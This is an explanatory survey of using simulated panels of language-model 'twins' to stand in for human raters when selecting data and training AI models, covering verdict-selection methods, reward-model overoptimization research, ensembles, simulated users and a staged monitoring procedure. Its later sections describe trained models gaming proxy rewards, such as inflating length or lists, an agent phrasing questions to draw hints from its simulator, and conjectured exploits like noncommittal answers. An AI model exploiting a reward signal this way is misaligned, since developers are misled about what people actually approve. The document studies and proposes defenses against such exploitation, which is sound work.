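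The developer has to estimate the typical error from held-out verdicts on similar cases. If all the models share an error that the held-out cases don't reveal, the score will be low where it should be high. The 400 randomly chosen comparisons guard against this. If the models are badly wrong on 2% of the comparisons below the threshold, the sample will include about eight of them. Ten members are enough to notice many such errors. Suppose the models predict that 95% of the panel would accept a response, but only 60% would. At least four of the ten members will then reject it about 62% of the time, which would happen only about once in 1,000 cases if the prediction were right.

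Only the random sample shows how accurate the models are on the cases left to them. The other 1,600 cases were chosen because the models were expected to do badly on them.

### What selecting the right cases adds

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example from Wayfair, a furniture retailer. The task was to decide whether a photograph met 11 rules for a product's main image. A small router estimated how likely a language model was to succeed with and without step-by-step reasoning. It sent an image to a person if the model would probably fail both ways, or if neither way was likely enough to succeed. Lyu and colleagues set the thresholds for these two conditions on 1,403 images, aiming to send fewer than 20% to people, and tested them on another 1,405.

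The router sent 21.7% of the test images to people, slightly more than planned, and reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 69.5% for a version without human review. But Lyu and colleagues counted every human decision as correct, so sending the same share at random would have raised accuracy to about 76%. Choosing the images carefully therefore accounts for about half of the 13-point gain. A simpler rule, based on the language model's stated confidence, reached 82.0% while sending 20.0% of images to people. A developer should compare any elaborate router with both random selection and a simple confidence rule.

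This work belongs to a wider field, *learning to defer*, in which researchers train a system to decide when to predict and when to hand a case to an expert. Lyu and colleagues note that these methods usually assume a fixed model or a fixed expert. A diagnostic system may do better by keeping some cases, because the expert can be wrong, but panel members' verdicts are the standard the models are meant to match. A single member's verdict also doesn't settle what the panel thinks, so the system has to decide how many members to ask, and which ones.

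### Choosing whose verdicts to collect

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), a method for choosing which members to ask. It starts with a model's predictions of every person's choice in every comparison and selects which predictions to replace with real answers.

The score for each prediction is an estimate of its Brier score. The person's real choice is unknown, so WAPA uses the average prediction of several other language models in its place. If the first model gives A a probability p and the others average q, the score is

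s = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term comes from the gap between the models, and the second is the uncertainty that remains if q is right. When the first model predicts 90% and the others average 50%, the score is 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41. When they all predict 90%, the score is 0.09.

A person's *utility*, U, is 1 minus the average score over all of that person's comparisons, with a score of zero for those the person has answered. It measures how well the data represent the person. WAPA combines everyone's utilities into a measure of total welfare,

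J = Σ w (U + ε)^ρ / ρ,

where w is the importance the developer gives each person, ε is a small positive shift, and ρ controls how much priority goes to people whom the data represent badly. When ρ is 1, an improvement counts equally for everyone. For lower values, it counts more for people with low utility.

WAPA then follows a greedy rule. It picks the comparison whose answer would raise J most, updates that person's utility and repeats until the budget runs out. With M comparisons per person, each answer raises J by approximately

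(s / M) × w × (U + ε)^(ρ − 1).

Ding and colleagues used a ρ of −5 and an ε of 0.5 in their main experiments. The last factor is then (0.7 + 0.5)^−6 = 0.335 for a person with a utility of 0.7, and (0.9 + 0.5)^−6 = 0.133 for a person with a utility of 0.9. If their scores and values of w are equal, an answer from the first person counts 2.5 times as much as one from the second. Ding and colleagues proved that the greedy rule gives the highest possible J for the estimated scores, but the proof doesn't cover errors in those scores.

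If all the language models wrongly predict 95%, the score is only 0.05 and WAPA will probably never ask the member. Inconsistent members cause the opposite problem. When p and q are both 50%, the score is 0.25 even if the member is simply torn, so WAPA may spend the budget on answers that would be different next week. Retest data would let the developer subtract the part of the score that comes from inconsistency.

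### How much WAPA's choices improved training

Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four collections of comparisons, each covering 67 to 77 personas. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Using real labels for the 20% of comparisons that WAPA selected closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training entirely on predicted labels and training entirely on real ones. Selecting the comparisons whose predictions the model was least sure of closed 40% to 49% of the gap, and selecting at random closed roughly 40%.

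However, these "real" labels came from preferences that a language model had generated for synthetic personas, not from people. The gap between predicted and real labels was also small. On new comparisons for one collection, the average utility was 83.4 with predicted labels, 84.8 with WAPA and 85.0 with real labels, on a scale where 100 is perfect. With a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was over 6 points and WAPA closed only 28% to 33% of it, though its gain in points was larger.

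Giving badly represented people extra weight made little difference. When everyone had the same w, changing ρ from 1 to −5 improved the labels of the worst-represented tenth by less than 0.3 points before training. One reason may be that people's utilities were close together. In one collection, they averaged 82 overall and 77 in the lowest tenth, which gives a weight ratio of only about 1.25. After training, four combinations of w and ρ gave results within 0.13 points of each other. Choosing informative comparisons mattered much more than adjusting the priorities.

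Ding and colleagues also tested the selection step on real survey answers from 3,130 people in the US, but didn't train a model on the resulting labels. When everyone had equal priority, the labels were about 3.5 points better on average than those from the best alternative method.

A 20% budget would be far beyond the invented panel, because replacing a fifth of the 10 million predicted verdicts would take each member about 333 hours. The extra 20,000 verdicts would replace 0.2% of the predictions, less than the smallest budget in any of these tests.

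### Asking ten members and predicting the other 90

Instead of treating each verdict separately, a developer can use a few members' verdicts on a new case to predict the rest. Suppose past verdicts divide the panel into a bloc of 60 members and a bloc of 40. The developer asks five members from each about a new response. Four of the five approve in the larger bloc and one of the five in the smaller, so the estimated approval rate is

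0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%.

If these are also the blocs' true approval rates, the standard error is about 13 points, compared with 16 for ten members chosen from the whole panel. Knowing the blocs makes ten members as informative as 15 chosen from the whole panel. The benefit disappears if members don't split by bloc on the new case.

The developer can then combine the members' answers with the models' prediction. Suppose the simulated panelists predict 70% approval with a typical error of 17 points, the figure estimated earlier from the twins in the 19 studies. Suppose also that ten randomly chosen members split evenly, which gives an estimate of 50% with a standard error of about 15 points. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared error gives about 59%, with a typical error of 11 points. This assumes the models overestimate approval as often as they underestimate it. If they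 usually overestimate it, the combined figure will usually be too high.

In *Whom to Query for What*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) automate the choice of which questions to ask and whom to ask. They represent people, demographic traits and possible answers as points in a network, and link each person to their traits and answers. A graph neural network gives each point a list of numbers based on its links, so people with similar traits and answers get similar lists. The program sorts people into clusters and asks the most central person in each. It then adds the new answers to the network and predicts everyone else's. A language model, trained on earlier people's answers, selects the question that should most reduce uncertainty about people's other answers.

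On CES, a US election survey, the method improved predictions by more than 12% in relative terms when it could ask only 10% of the respondents. But the network had already learned from other people's answers to the same questions, so the result applies to new people answering known questions, not to new cases. The method also adds its own predictions to each person's record before choosing the next question, so an early mistake could affect later choices.

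Always asking the most central members of each cluster also means that someone with unusual views may never be asked. Choosing at random within each cluster avoids this and spreads the work more evenly. The developer should use the answers mainly to estimate how the panel splits, because ten answers are unlikely to reveal which of the other 90 members dissent.

### Correcting an average with a small human sample

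*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, can also use a random sample of human verdicts to correct bias in the models' averages. In its simplest form, the corrected average is the models' average over all cases plus the average human-minus-model difference on the cases people have judged.

Suppose the models predict an average approval rate of 0.70 over 10,000 cases. Members judge a random 400 of them, one member per case. On those 400, the models' average is 0.71 and the members' is 0.64. The corrected estimate is

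0.70 + (0.64 − 0.71) = 0.63.

The human verdicts alone give an estimate of 0.64. The models only adjust for the 400 sampled cases being slightly more appealing than the full 10,000, which lowers the estimate by 0.01.

How much precision the predictions add depends on r, their correlation with the human verdicts across cases. With 400 cases judged by members, the human average alone has a standard error of 2.4 points. At best, adding the predictions multiplies that error by √(1 − r²). If r is 0.8, the error falls to 1.4 points, as if members had judged about 1,100 cases. If r is 0.2, it falls only to 2.35 points, equivalent to judging 417 cases.

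Weak predictions can make the simple correction less precise than an estimate that ignores the models. If r is 0.2 and the predictions vary half as much as the verdicts, the standard error rises to 2.46 points. The developer can prevent this by multiplying the predictions by a constant, here 0.4, before applying the correction. The estimate becomes 0.64 + 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.71) = 0.636.

The formula requires a random sample, so the developer can't simply add the cases that were sent back because of their high scores. In the earlier plan, the panel judged all 1,600 high-scoring comparisons but only 400 of the other 98,400, so each of the 400 must count 246 times as much as each of the 1,600 in any estimate for the whole set.

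Correcting the average doesn't correct the individual labels. An average error of 7 points could mean that every prediction is 7 points too high, or that half of them are 14 points too high and the rest are right. In the second case, subtracting 7 points from every prediction would make the accurate half worse. Checking each topic separately takes more verdicts. If the 400 cases cover ten topics equally, the standard error for each topic is about 7.6 points, which is larger than the 7-point average error.

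In an optional extension of WAPA, Ding and colleagues tried to correct individual predictions using the models' errors on similar people. After training, the correction made little difference to how well the model predicted people's preferences on average, but it improved predictions for the people it predicted worst.

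## Training an AI model against simulated verdicts

Corrections based on a sample of human verdicts apply only to responses like those in the sample, and training changes the responses the model writes. The model learns to write more of whatever the simulated panel scores highly. Some of those responses deserve their scores, but the simulated panel overrates others of a kind that the members never judged.

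Suppose one response in 1,000 is of this kind, and the simulated panel scores it above all others. The invented panel's 40 held-out cases contain 80 responses, so the test has only an 8% chance of including at least one. But a developer who generates 1,000 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score will get an overrated response 63% of the time. With ten responses, this happens only 1% of the time, even though the simulated panel is equally accurate in both situations.

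*Overoptimization* is training that keeps raising the predicted reward while the verdicts of real people stop improving or get worse.

### A gold model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Human verdicts would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, optimized language models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxies' scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose at first and then fell.

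They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Gao and colleagues measured how far a model had moved from its starting point with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which can also measure the error in a predicted spread of opinion. Here, the trained model's probability of writing each of its responses is divided by the initial model's, and the KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of that ratio. It is 0 if the model has not changed and about 2.3 if the trained model is typically ten times as likely as the initial model to write those responses. For best-of-n sampling, it is log n − (n − 1)/n.

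The KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(a − bd),

where a is the rate of improvement at the start and b shows how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. The curve peaks at d = a/2b. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5:

| d | KL divergence | Responses per prompt (n) | True reward |
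|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 0 |

Going from 147 responses to 1,400 adds only 0.05 to the true reward, so a developer who stops well before the peak loses little. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

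For reinforcement learning, the best formula was R = d(a − b log d), with different values of a and b. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to reach the same gold score, so a developer can't apply a safe limit for one method to the other.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking high scores still raises the true reward, though by less than the proxy predicts.

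### How much drift the data can support

Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A proxy trained on the invented panel's verdicts could do just as badly, because those 20,000 verdicts cover only 200 different comparisons.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of drift depends on the number of comparisons. In their simplified setting, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ. They proved that the average gain over the initial model cannot exceed

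σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift cannot raise this limit and risks overoptimization. If p is 1%, the logarithm is 7.6 for 100,000 comparisons and 9.9 for a million. Ten times as much data therefore raises the greatest possible gain by only 14%.

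In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. But the labels came from the gold model, sometimes with random noise. A simulated panel adds a second gap, between its labels and the members' verdicts. More simulated verdicts help a reward model match the simulated panel, but they don't narrow that gap. A developer who enters the number of simulated verdicts as M will therefore overestimate how much drift is safe. Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and what people want as the main limitation of their experiment.

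Overoptimization can occur even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### Whether a diverse jury resists exploitation

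If the jurors' errors are independent, a simulated jury of 100 should be harder to exploit than a single reward model, because a bad response can win only when many jurors overrate it.

For example, let the true quality of responses have a standard deviation of 1, and each juror's errors have a standard deviation of 1 as well. If both are normally distributed, the share of the predicted improvement that turns out to be real is

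1 / (1 + v),

where v is the variance of the error in the jury's average. For one juror, v is 1 and half of the improvement is real. For 100 jurors with independent errors, v is 0.01 and 99% is real. But if any two jurors' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 jurors are worth only about 3.3 independent ones, so v is about 0.3 and only 77% is real. Training can make this worse by moving the model toward responses on which the shared error is larger.

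Different personas don't make the twins' errors independent. If the language model they share treats a confident tone as careful reasoning, it may do so for all 100 twins. Personal reward models such as LoRe can have the same weakness, because when all the shared scoring functions score a response too high, every member's model does too.

A jury that only picks a winner from a short list, as in Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, is harder to exploit than one that supplies rewards throughout training, because the model is optimized less against the jury's verdicts.

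### What ensembles have achieved

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this defense in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* by training five copies of a proxy reward model from different random starting points. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty proportional to their variance. To imitate human disagreement, they also tried mislabeling 25% of the comparisons.

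With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the gold score never fell under the lowest-score or variance-penalty method. It fell with the plain average when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small penalty on KL divergence to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent overoptimization, which noticeably reduced performance.

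Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with reward models trained on human preferences. Models that were about equally accurate on ordinary responses often disagreed about the best ones. Two models that had different random seeds in their initial training on text picked different winners from 16 responses more than half the time. Ensembles of such models worked better than ensembles of models that shared their initial training. With the largest models, the Reddit post summaries chosen by ensembles with different seeds beat the initial model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared initial training and 85.3% for single models.

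But even the better ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%. In the human comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers had contained lists, so the data gave no sign that people wanted more. In another task, summaries doubled in length, and in a third, training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers. The reward models can all make the same error on responses unlike their training data, so their agreement on such a response is weak evidence that it is good.

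Some later ensembles need less computation because their members share more of the same model. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a design in which several scoring heads use the same language model, and cites a comparison in which ensembles built with small trainable add-ons resisted exploitation better than those with separate heads. In both designs, the jurors share a base model, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be a source of shared errors.

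A variance penalty can also do harm if a developer applies it across panel members, because it then lowers a response's score for real disagreement as well as for modeling error. Suppose half the members would give a response 3 points and the other half 1, while everyone would give a bland alternative 1.6. The divisive response has the higher average, 2, but its variance is 1. With the variance weighted by 0.5, its score drops to 1.5, below the bland response's 1.6. To avoid this, the developer can build several models of each member, each on a different language model, and penalize only the variance among models of the same member.

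### Evidence from simulated users

Some developers already train AI models in conversation with simulated users. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. They set the simulator's temperature to 0.1 in one version, so that its messages varied little, and to 1.0 in the other. The agent earned higher rewards, and reached them sooner, with the low-temperature simulator.

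The difference looked like better learning until Zeng and colleagues tested the agents with GPT-4.1 as the simulated customer. On retail tasks, the score of the agent trained with the low-variation simulator peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, while the other agent's score held steady or rose and eventually overtook it. There was no decline when the test used DeepSeek-V3.2, the training simulator, so a developer who tested only with that model would have missed the problem. The researchers suspect that the first agent had learned to phrase its questions in ways that drew hints from DeepSeek-V3.2.

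More variation helped here because it made the customer less predictable, but a higher temperature would not restore the views that a simulated panel loses.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of an assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 real people compare the results on writing tasks. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was a model fine-tuned on messages from real users. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, so the training made no detectable difference. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time.

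The results were very different in conversations with the role-playing simulator, where the assistant's score from language-model judges rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the fine-tuned simulator, which was not used to train that assistant, the score still rose from 60.9 to 72.9. Changing the simulator therefore reduced the overestimate but did not eliminate it. The people judged only writing tasks, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

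Improving the role-player helped the assistant less than replacing it with a fine-tuned simulator. On WildBench, a benchmark made from real users' requests, the assistant trained with the plain role-player beat the untrained one 55% of the time. Adding personas to the role-player raised this to 61%, and using the fine-tuned simulator raised it to 68%. A larger language model raised the fine-tuned simulator's result to 75% but gave the role-player no significant gain. These results favor simulated panelists fitted to members' recorded verdicts over ones that only play a described person. The evidence is indirect because the simulated users in both studies held conversations rather than judging responses.

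The decisive test would be to train a model against a simulated public panel and then have the real panel judge its responses. None of the experiments on simulated panelists described so far did this, and there may be no published experiment that has. The closest is the study in which 28 volunteers judged responses adjusted to each person's own estimated preferences, but it tested personalization rather than training for a whole panel.

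### Likely exploits in value-laden cases

The documented exploits, such as lists and excessive length, mostly concern form. Value-laden cases may invite others. The following three are conjectures:

- *Noncommittal answers.* On a divided question, a response that takes no side may get a middling score from every simulated member and win on average. Real members might also accept it in a single case, but dislike a chatbot that never answers. Members who judge one response at a time wouldn't see that pattern.
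- *Moral vocabulary.* If a persona records that a member values fairness, a twin may favor any response that mentions fairness, whatever it recommends.
- *Appeals to the majority.* A phrase such as "most people would agree" may raise predicted approval because agreement often follows such phrases in the text that language models learn from.

A developer can test for these before training by adding a phrase to a random half of the responses in a set of new cases. If the phrase raises simulated approval by 12 points but the members' approval by only 1, the trained model will probably learn to use it. During training, the developer should track how often each feature appears, as Eisenstein and colleagues did with lists. A sudden rise is a reason to ask the members to judge the responses, even if the predicted reward still looks good.

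### Monitoring and stopping

The developer should decide on the checks before training starts. One workable procedure for the invented panel is this:

1. Set a limit on KL divergence and divide it into ten stages.
2. Build a second simulated jury on a different language model, keep it out of training, and have it score samples of the trained model's responses throughout.
3. After each stage, have ten members judge each of 100 new prompts, comparing the current version's response with that of the best earlier version. Show the two in random order without saying which is which.
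4. If the members prefer the earlier version in two checks in a row, stop and go back to it, even if the predicted reward is still rising.
5. Refit the simulated panelists with the new verdicts before training any further.

The ten checks take 10,000 verdicts, or 100 minutes per member. If the current version's true win rate varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 20 points, the result of each check has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the current versions have a true win rate of 46%, the rule stops training after two checks about 89% of the time, and if their true win rate is 54%, two checks in a row wrongly stop it less than 1% of the time. The developer should also look at each group's verdicts, because a version can gain with the majority while losing with a minority.

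The usual way to limit drift from the initial model, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to reduce the reward by τ times the KL divergence, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. If τ is 0.1 and the trained model is ten times as likely as the initial model to write a response, the reward for that response falls by 0.23. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. The penalty therefore makes training safer only by keeping the model closer to its starting point.

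A short pilot run can suggest where to set the limit, but only roughly. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the true reward is 0.8 at d = 1 and 1.2 at d = 2. If the developer measured 1.3 instead of 1.2 at the second point, the fitted peak would move from d = 2.5 to d = 3.2. In best-of-n sampling, that is a change from about 1,400 responses per prompt to about 60,000. Because a small measurement error can move the peak this far, it is better to use the curve to plan the checks than as a substitute for them.

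*The second jury.* A second simulated jury is easy to consult between human checks. If the training jury's scores rise while the second jury's stay flat, the developer should do the next human check sooner. The second jury needs a different language model and different training data from the training jury. Eisenstein and colleagues found more signs of exploitation when they used a judge that had not learned from the reward models' comparisons than when they used one that had. The results of Suh and colleagues show why the developer shouldn't skip a human check just because the second jury's scores are rising.

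*Refitting.* Fresh verdicts teach the simulated panelists about the kinds of response that the trained model has started to write. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage, the final reward rises by

b × d × log k.

With b = 0.2, d = 5 and four stages, the gain is 1.4. The calculation relies on the untested assumptions that a and b stay the same after every refit and that the distances can be added together. Refitting also can't recover the improvement lost to ordinary random errors.

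*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that updates the reward model at every training step without asking anyone. The reward model receives the internal activity of the model being trained and learns from the responses it has itself scored highest and lowest. The paper reports win rates 5.2% to 8.0% higher on a standard test of chatbots. But these updates contain no human verdicts that could correct the reward model if it gives high scores to a new kind of response that the panel's members dislike.

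The developer should keep some prompts and panel members out of every earlier check and use them only once, to test the final version after choosing it. If ten versions were equally good and the developer picked the one with the highest measured win rate, that win rate would be about 4 points too high on average, because the version would have scored highest by luck.
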